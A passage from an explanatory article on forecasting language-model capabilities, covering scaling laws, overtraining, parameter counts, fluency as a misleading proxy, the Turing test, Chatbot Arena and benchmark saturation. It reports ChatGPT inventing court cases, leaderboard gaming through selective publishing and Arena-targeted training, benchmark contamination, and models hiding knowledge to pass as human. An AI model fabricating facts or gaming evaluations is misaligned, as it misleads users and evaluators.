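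These figures are not real forecasts for such a model. The largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters, and 100 trillion is about 6,000 times more. The imagined model would also have only 0.003 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five reconstructed runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because their losses were much higher than the formula could explain. The real loss could therefore be well above 1.96. *Skaling* (2026) tested the same type of formula on another collection of training runs and found that its error was roughly three times as large at the farthest points outside the fitted range as within it. Even near Chinchilla's scale, the best split between parameters and tokens is uncertain. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' data are compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per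 parameter.

### Why the earlier law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the problem was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned the same long decline for every model, so if they measured the loss early in a run, the rate was still high and the loss was worse than in a short run with a decline planned for its length. Two studies from June 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the problem.

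Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count embedding parameters, which encode vocabulary and word position. These parameters are a tiny share of a large model but make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters. As a small model grows, the count without embeddings therefore rises proportionally faster than the true total, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

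To test this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, then excluded embeddings from the parameter counts. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. They also trained five very small real models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

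Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' result and then correct one thing at a time. They started from the raw exponent of 0.88, which an adjustment had later lowered to 0.73. Their reproduction gave 0.84 on one of their two datasets. When they counted the computation in the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had also ignored, the exponent fell to 0.71.

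Porian and colleagues next shortened the warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long warmup for every model, and the smallest models should have finished training before it ended. These models seemed to need more text than they did, so the best amount of text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Matching the warmup to model size brought the exponent to 0.60. Planning the learning rate's decline separately for each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, only lowered it to 0.57. Porian and colleagues then returned to a constant learning rate, tuned the other training settings for each model size, and got 0.50.

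The two studies differ slightly on how much each cause contributed, but both trace the error to details that matter in small models but much less in large ones. A forecaster could not have seen this from the graphs. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the mistaken law, it fitted the same dataset with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit).

The 20-to-1 rule has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts of Hoffmann and colleagues' models differ by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Only errors that affect small and large models differently, such as leaving out a fixed number of parameters, changed how the ratio varies with compute. The best ratio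 may also depend on the quality of the text, as Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek which found that better data needs fewer tokens per parameter.

### Overtraining

As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day also has to pay for the answers. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost:

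total compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens processed in use

The factor is two for inference because running a model doesn't require the backward pass used in training. A model of Chinchilla's size would use more compute for inference than for training after processing 4.2 trillion tokens. Both amounts rise with the number of parameters, so training a smaller model for longer than is compute-optimal can reduce total compute. This is called overtraining, although it's deliberate and doesn't harm the model.

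Sardana and colleagues calculated how much compute developers could save at the same predicted loss. For a model expected to process 2 trillion tokens in use, matching the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model takes 17% less total compute if the developer instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. The savings are small when expected use is light.

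They also tested whether small models eventually stop learning. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, and trained the smallest size on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the end, and scores on a broad set of tests also improved. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary runs would predict. A forecaster who applies the Chinchilla formula to a heavily overtrained model will probably overestimate its performance.

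Meta's Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how quickly the practice spread. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 22 tokens per parameter for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA of February 2023. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from July 2023, had 29, and Llama 3, from April 2024, had 214 at the same size. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, training compute rose about tenfold while the parameter count stayed the same. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with Llama 3's compute would have had about 260 billion parameters. So a forecaster who had replaced Kaplan and colleagues' law with the newer one would still have predicted a model almost four times too large.

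The shift was widespread among open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per parameter, counting only the parameters that process each token, has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

### The best models get smaller

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best commercial models, but the models' prices and speeds give some indication. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used them to estimate how model sizes had changed since GPT-4. He puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would be less than a fiftieth of its rumored size. If the earlier growth had continued, the best models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated about 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

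The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most about 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150. Erdil modeled how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on current chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Open models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks.

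Erdil gave several reasons for the change. Developers had switched from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, and after ChatGPT, demand for answers was so high that overtraining was worthwhile. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a larger one, made small models better. Companies also wanted models that could reason at length before answering, which is slow and expensive with a large model. He estimated that a company could run a 100-trillion-parameter model on existing hardware, but only at about $3,000 per million tokens and 10 to 20 tokens a second.

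He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the change of scaling law could happen only once and he doubted that demand would jump like that again. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

### Total and active parameters

The "size" of a sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, can mean its total parameters, which are all the numbers the developer has to store, or its active parameters, which are the ones that process any given token. Training compute depends on the active count. In the table, the GPT-3 row and the compute for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are calculated with the usual rule. The other figures are from Epoch AI.

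| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 20 | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 214 | 214 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
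| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 22 | 400 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 16 | 484 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. It trained on slightly less text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for its total parameter count, but 24 times as much as the rule recommends for its active count. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, so it doesn't specify which count to use. Readers therefore can't infer much about cost or ability from a headline about a "trillion-parameter model" unless it also gives the active count and the amount of training text.

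Forecasters could try to improve the proxy by recording the amount of training text along with model size, but this still leaves out the model's design and the kind of text it trained on. Liu and colleagues point out that a trillion copies of the word "the" would teach a model nothing. On LAMBADA, adding details about design and the kind of text cut their prediction error by a further 28%.

### What size still predicts

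Parameter counts remain useful for estimating how many facts a model can recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, without search or other tools, on 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Among the open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones clearly tended to answer more questions correctly.

However, larger models were not consistently better at declining questions they could not answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues' main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question scores better than answering it wrongly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but got the highest score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Parameter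 count did not predict this score well. One NVIDIA model with 9 billion parameters scored higher than others of its size or larger.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains why knowledge of facts might depend on a model's size when other abilities don't. A model can learn a general method for solving equations, and better training can fit that method into fewer parameters. But a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened. It has to store the year, which takes about 9 bits even if the possible range is only about 500 years. Earlier experiments found that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

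Li tested this on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using 1,400 questions that ranged from well-known facts to the work of little-cited researchers. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.91. Newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size, although Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter on ordinary benchmarks doubles every three and a half months. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41, which makes sense because an expert can hold a fact even if most tokens never pass through it. So the size of the trillion-parameter open models of 2026 does help them recall facts, even though each token uses only a small part of the model. Still, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably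 name the field and one real piece of work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

The link is probably somewhat weaker than Li's figures suggest. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favors questions that larger models answer better. A larger model also can't recall facts that it hasn't had enough text to learn. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but with five examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 64% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, compared with 73% for Chinchilla.

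Li also used the relation in reverse, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from their performance on knowledge questions. The estimates suggest that several plausibly have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, which fits Erdil's expectation that sizes would grow again. But each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

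## 2022 to 2025: conversational fluency misleads in both directions

Most people who formed an opinion about language models after 2022 talked to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and judged its ability by how well it talked. They had never looked at a parameter count or a scaling law. Conversational fluency is also a capability proxy, and it seemed more direct than model size because anyone could check it in five minutes.

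### Why fluent text looks like thought

Until recently, readers could assume that a coherent paragraph came from a person who knew things and had reasons for writing. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) argue that people therefore treat sentences as evidence of the mind behind them, and that they do the same with machines. They call this mistake the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy.

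Even a simple program can lead people to mistake conversation for understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. It had no knowledge of the subjects users raised, but some of them confided in it and felt that it understood them. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's chat model LaMDA was sentient. His evidence was mostly conversations in which the model described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google rejected the claim and fired Lemoine the next month. A model trained on human writing could produce such sentences whether or not it had feelings, so the transcripts couldn't show whether LaMDA was sentient.

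OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The model behind it was a modest improvement on models programmers had been using for months, but now anyone could talk to it for free. Public expectations rose faster than the model's reliability. Sam Altman warned in December that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness". A few months later, a New York lawyer filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer. A judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

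### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide language skill into two parts. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. For example, English speakers reject "a days" but accept "a beautiful five days in New York". Functional competence is the ability to use language to achieve things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

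The evidence for this division comes from human brains. A network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Models might be organized quite differently, but *Large Language Models* (2023) calls the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

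Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had come close to human level in formal competence in English, while their functional competence remained patchy. Models as small as GPT-2 already had much of this formal competence, which then levelled off. After that, people could no longer use correct, natural prose to tell apart models that differed widely in reasoning.

One error is to infer from good prose that a model can also reason and get its facts right. The opposite error is to conclude, because fluency proves little, that models lack these other abilities and will not gain them. Mahowald and colleagues avoided both errors. They argued that learning to predict words does not necessarily give a model functional competence, but they also noted that text conveys a great deal of human knowledge and reasoning, and they left open how far models could get. They added that developers were already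 turning to reinforcement learning and external tools to improve functional competence.

### The sceptics' case

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, are the best-known critics of claims that fluent models understand language. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together from statistics about how words combine, without reference to meaning. Bender (2024) argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and a model trains only on the forms. On this account, the model's coherence is "in the eye of the beholder" because readers supply the meaning.

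Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. After listening long enough, the octopus can cut in and imitate one of them in small talk. Then the other castaway says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so it can't help.

This explains well why LaMDA's talk of feelings proved nothing and why ChatGPT could cite nonexistent court cases, but it was a bad guide to what models would learn to do. Bender and Koller tried the bear question and some simple sums on GPT-2 and got poor answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, added two-digit numbers correctly every time when its prompt included a few examples. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that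 an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly about a year later.

The forecasts failed partly because people write so much about the world that a model can learn a lot about it from their text. Developers also stopped training models on text prediction alone. They added reinforcement learning on programs and mathematics problems with checkable answers, which gives a model information that the text by itself does not contain. Bender and Koller had granted that data beyond form could teach a model some aspects of meaning. Forecasting a model's capabilities does not require settling whether it understands anything.

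In their September 2026 MIT Technology Review article *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender applied their criticism to a series of company announcements. Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed hacking incidents involving their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a mathematical breakthrough. According to Gebru and Bender, experts who looked closer found that the hacks resulted from poor security and that the mathematics was less novel than it seemed. They also argued that the phrase "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. In October 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, Gebru called the systems "faulty, unreliable" and accused executives of marketing them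 as superintelligent.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the complaint about marketing to the 1950s, when John McCarthy and colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal. Bender argues that using one name for protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots suggests that a single technology can do all these things. This is a useful warning to forecasters because success in one of these fields is little evidence of how well a system built for another will perform.

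The argument about responsibility also holds, however capable the models are. The argument about novelty is weaker evidence about capability. A mathematical result can be less original than a company's publicity suggests and still be far beyond what GPT-2 could do, since GPT-2 gave poor answers to simple sums. The argument about poor security is similarly limited, because breaking into badly protected systems takes real ability, even if better protection would have stopped the model.

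### Raters who liked the imitation

Fluent answers also led people to overestimate some models. By early 2023 several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and the makers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with proprietary models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building imitation models. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

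On benchmarks, however, the same training brought no improvement and sometimes did harm. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 on the question-answering test Natural Questions before it and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had picked up ChatGPT's style:

| Measure of style | LLaMA before | After imitation training | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
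| Authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

One question was how a certain machine-learning method improves on an older one. ChatGPT's answer and the imitation's both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation's was completely wrong.

Crowd workers without expertise, or without time to check, could easily miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues had also left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, which may have made the imitations look even better. The raters did notice some differences in ability, and gave higher marks to imitations built on larger models. But their votes made a model that knew much less than ChatGPT look like its equal. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern when it was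 used as the judge.

The imitation model did gain knowledge when its training targeted knowledge. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, the same LLaMA model scored 27. Human ratings of general conversation could not have shown which of the two training sets taught the model more facts.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 284 people, 126 of them psychology undergraduates and the rest paid online participants. The interrogator messaged the person and the machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Some models had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who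 knows internet culture and uses slang. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a real human significantly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. This result held in both groups of participants and is strong evidence that the model can imitate a person. But the scores make no sense as a ranking of capability. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which came out 58 years later, and a prompt that gave GPT-4.5 a personality but no new skills doubled its score.

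The interrogators' questions explain much of this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Style was the reason they gave most often for their verdicts, at 27%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of a human, so a capable model has to hide some of its knowledge to do well.

The outcome also depends on the rules and the players. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely with an older model, and only one participant mistook it for a person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, a language with much less training text. It also describes a game among rock climbers in which a model knew the facts and the slang but failed to talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. Jones and Bergen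 say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. This is useful for people worried about fraud, but forecasters can't use it to judge whether a model can do a day's work.

### Votes for the better answer

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then estimates a strength for every model from all the votes, using a formula that also serves to rank athletes:

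probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Chatbot Arena converts the strengths it estimates for models from users' votes into scores like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points to about 52%. Companies began to advertise their models' rankings, which gave them a reason to optimize for the votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Every score is partly luck, so the best of 27 scores will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

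To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models landed between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that may choose which score to publish can rank higher by publishing the better one. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

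"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper, measured what a company could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from the site. On 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as judge, the copy with no such data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time. The copy with 30% won 42.7% of the time, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The added data didn't improve scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that tests knowledge, where the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclosed this. That interest doesn't explain why two identical copies of another model got different scores on the site.

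Llama 4 also showed how poorly a leaderboard rank could reflect the released model. In April 2025, a version of its Maverick model that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not performance on long tasks with real consequences. If so, the leaderboards can also hide progress. A model might become much better at long tasks but win hardly any more votes, because few visitors submit long tasks.

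### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025. Few models had been better at conversation. It reached the top of Chatbot Arena within a week, and Jones and Bergen reported its Turing test victory in March. Reviews were still lukewarm. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. He posted five pairs of unlabelled answers from the two models and asked readers which they preferred. They chose GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

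The difference was clearer in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems on the AIME competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering) released four weeks earlier, solved 87%. GPT-4.5 passed most easily for a human but was far from the best at mathematics, so a forecaster who took it as the state of the art would have missed most of the recent progress.

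GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Altman had compared using it to talking with an expert with a PhD, but many users were disappointed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o the same day, then restored it for paying users within days after people who preferred its warmer tone demanded it back. A fault in the system that decides how much reasoning each question needs also made GPT-5 perform worse at first. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker what would follow if AI did not get much better than this.

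The disappointed users had a point about ordinary chat. GPT-4o could already write a polite email or suggest a recipe about as well as most people could judge, so they would notice little improvement in a better model. Most users also had no experience with reasoning models, which were improving fastest. According to Altman, 7% of subscribers to the $20 plan and fewer than 1% of free users used one on a given day before GPT-5 arrived.

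Progress was clearer on harder tasks in the same months. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, OpenAI reported scores of about 31% for GPT-4o, 38% for GPT-4.5 and 75% for GPT-5. In July 2025, less than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

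The evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. The equivalent length for OpenAI's o3, released in April, was about an hour and a half. The length of tasks that models could complete at this success rate had been growing faster since 2024. GPT-5 was a clear advance on a four-month-old model, even though it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Many people expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 in smaller steps, in reasoning models that most of them had never used.

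## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks saturate faster than expected

People who found GPT-5 disappointing in conversation could have seen clear progress on harder tests. But a benchmark separates the best models for a few years at most before it saturates, meaning that they all score near the maximum. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly responded by writing harder tests.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

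GLUE, released in April 2018, combined nine tasks on short English texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model passed the human score after 14 months. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, that took 20 months. Later, MMLU used exam questions, and GPQA used science questions that non-experts mostly get wrong even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge.

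| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Human score | First model above it | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (April 2018) | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | about 91, rarely reported since 2022 |
| SuperGLUE (May 2019) | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | about 91, rarely reported since 2022 |
| MMLU (September 2020) | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | low 90s since 2024 |
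| GPQA (November 2023) | 39% | 65% (experts) | September 2024 | above 90% since late 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | 8% | none | not applicable | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |

The last figure is Anthropic's reported score for Claude Fable 5.2. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined 1,000-question version of the same exam.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. It notes that models above the human score can still differ from one another, so passing that score does not by itself saturate a benchmark. By this definition, GLUE was saturated by about 2020, SuperGLUE by about 2022, MMLU during 2024 and GPQA by late 2025. Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's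 Last Exam.

MMLU took longer to saturate than either of its predecessors, so the lifespan of benchmarks did not shrink steadily. Even so, MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected, as Chinchilla's result showed in 2022.

A very low launch score can be misleading too. Humanity's Last Exam excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly in testing, so the 8% launch score was partly a result of how the questions were chosen. That score did not mean that models could answer only 8% of the hard questions an expert might ask.

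### Two wrong conclusions from a high score

One mistake is to conclude from a high score that a model has the ability the test is named after. By mid-2019, a model had outscored people on GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. The same year, Tom McCoy and colleagues examined models trained on one of GLUE's main tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From "the doctor was paid by the actor", the models usually inferred that the doctor paid the actor. They had learned that one sentence tends to follow from another when the two share most of their words, a rule that often gives the right answer on GLUE.

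Akhtar and colleagues note that if a test is valid, saturation may simply mean that models can do the task. A forecaster cannot tell from the score alone whether models have mastered the task, and so needs a different test of the same ability.

The other mistake is to treat scores levelling off near a benchmark's maximum as the end of progress. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published a comparison with the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. The MMLU score had risen only from 86.4% to 88.7%, but the GPQA score had risen from 35.7% to 53.6%.

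### Why straight lines fail

Scores can change speed even if ability improves at a constant rate. A common way to model this uses log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise of one unit multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. Suppose a model scores 5% and its successors gain one unit every half-year. The table compares their scores with a straight line through the first two scores.

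| Years after first score | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 28% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 28% |
| 2 | 74% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 43% |

After two and a half years, the forecast is less than half the true score of 89%, which the line would not reach for another three years. A forecaster who started later would overestimate the score instead. A line through 51% and 74% predicts 97% half a year later, when the true score is 89%, and then goes past 100%. In the half-year after the table ends, the score rises by only seven points, to 96%, although ability is improving as fast as before.

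Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen at about this pace, from 8% in January 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026. That is a gain of 3.5 units of log-odds in 22 months, or 0.95 per half-year. The comparison is rough because the later model used tools and the exam's makers had chosen questions that the earlier models got wrong.

Some evidence beyond this case also supports S-shaped curves. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the best scores of open models from pretraining compute. The S-curve's coverage in the next period differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

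Fitting the S-curve still requires a ceiling and a rate, which are hard to estimate from early scores. A forecaster with only the first two rows of the table would have to assume both. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, since guessing among four options averages 25%.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from the evaluation reports of major developers. For each one they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

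R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the gap is small compared with the statistical noise, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. The index was at least 0.7, which the paper calls high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how noise is estimated. The paper's estimate uses the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 93% on a 200-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The paper's method gives an index of 0.92, but using the full number of questions gives 0.31. Using the full number for all 60 benchmarks left only 18% of them in the same category. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the count.

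The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models tied at 20% would count as highly saturated even though scores could still rise a lot. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and acknowledge that they often cannot distinguish it from real saturation.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. The trend with age is not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a joint analysis. Larger tests held up better because they can detect smaller differences. Tests written by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

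Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

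Some tests have a practical ceiling well below 100% because their answer keys contain mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of MMLU and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions had errors, with more than half affected in virology. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on most of the flawed ones, so a capable and honest model may not score much above the low 90s. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam.

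Coding benchmarks can have similar faults. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software projects in training.

The second problem is contamination, where test questions or their answers enter the training data and make a model look better than it is. An extreme case may be a small open model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, which Zhang and colleagues found on a public leaderboard. It scored 48% on hard mathematics problems and the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%, but the researchers did not establish why.

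They also checked for contamination more systematically, using two mathematics tests. The 2025 AIME questions did not exist before February 2025, so only later models could have trained on them. If leaks had raised scores, those models should have done unusually well on AIME compared with MATH-500, an older test. Across 90 models, they found a small shift in that direction. It could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), but modest contamination remains possible.

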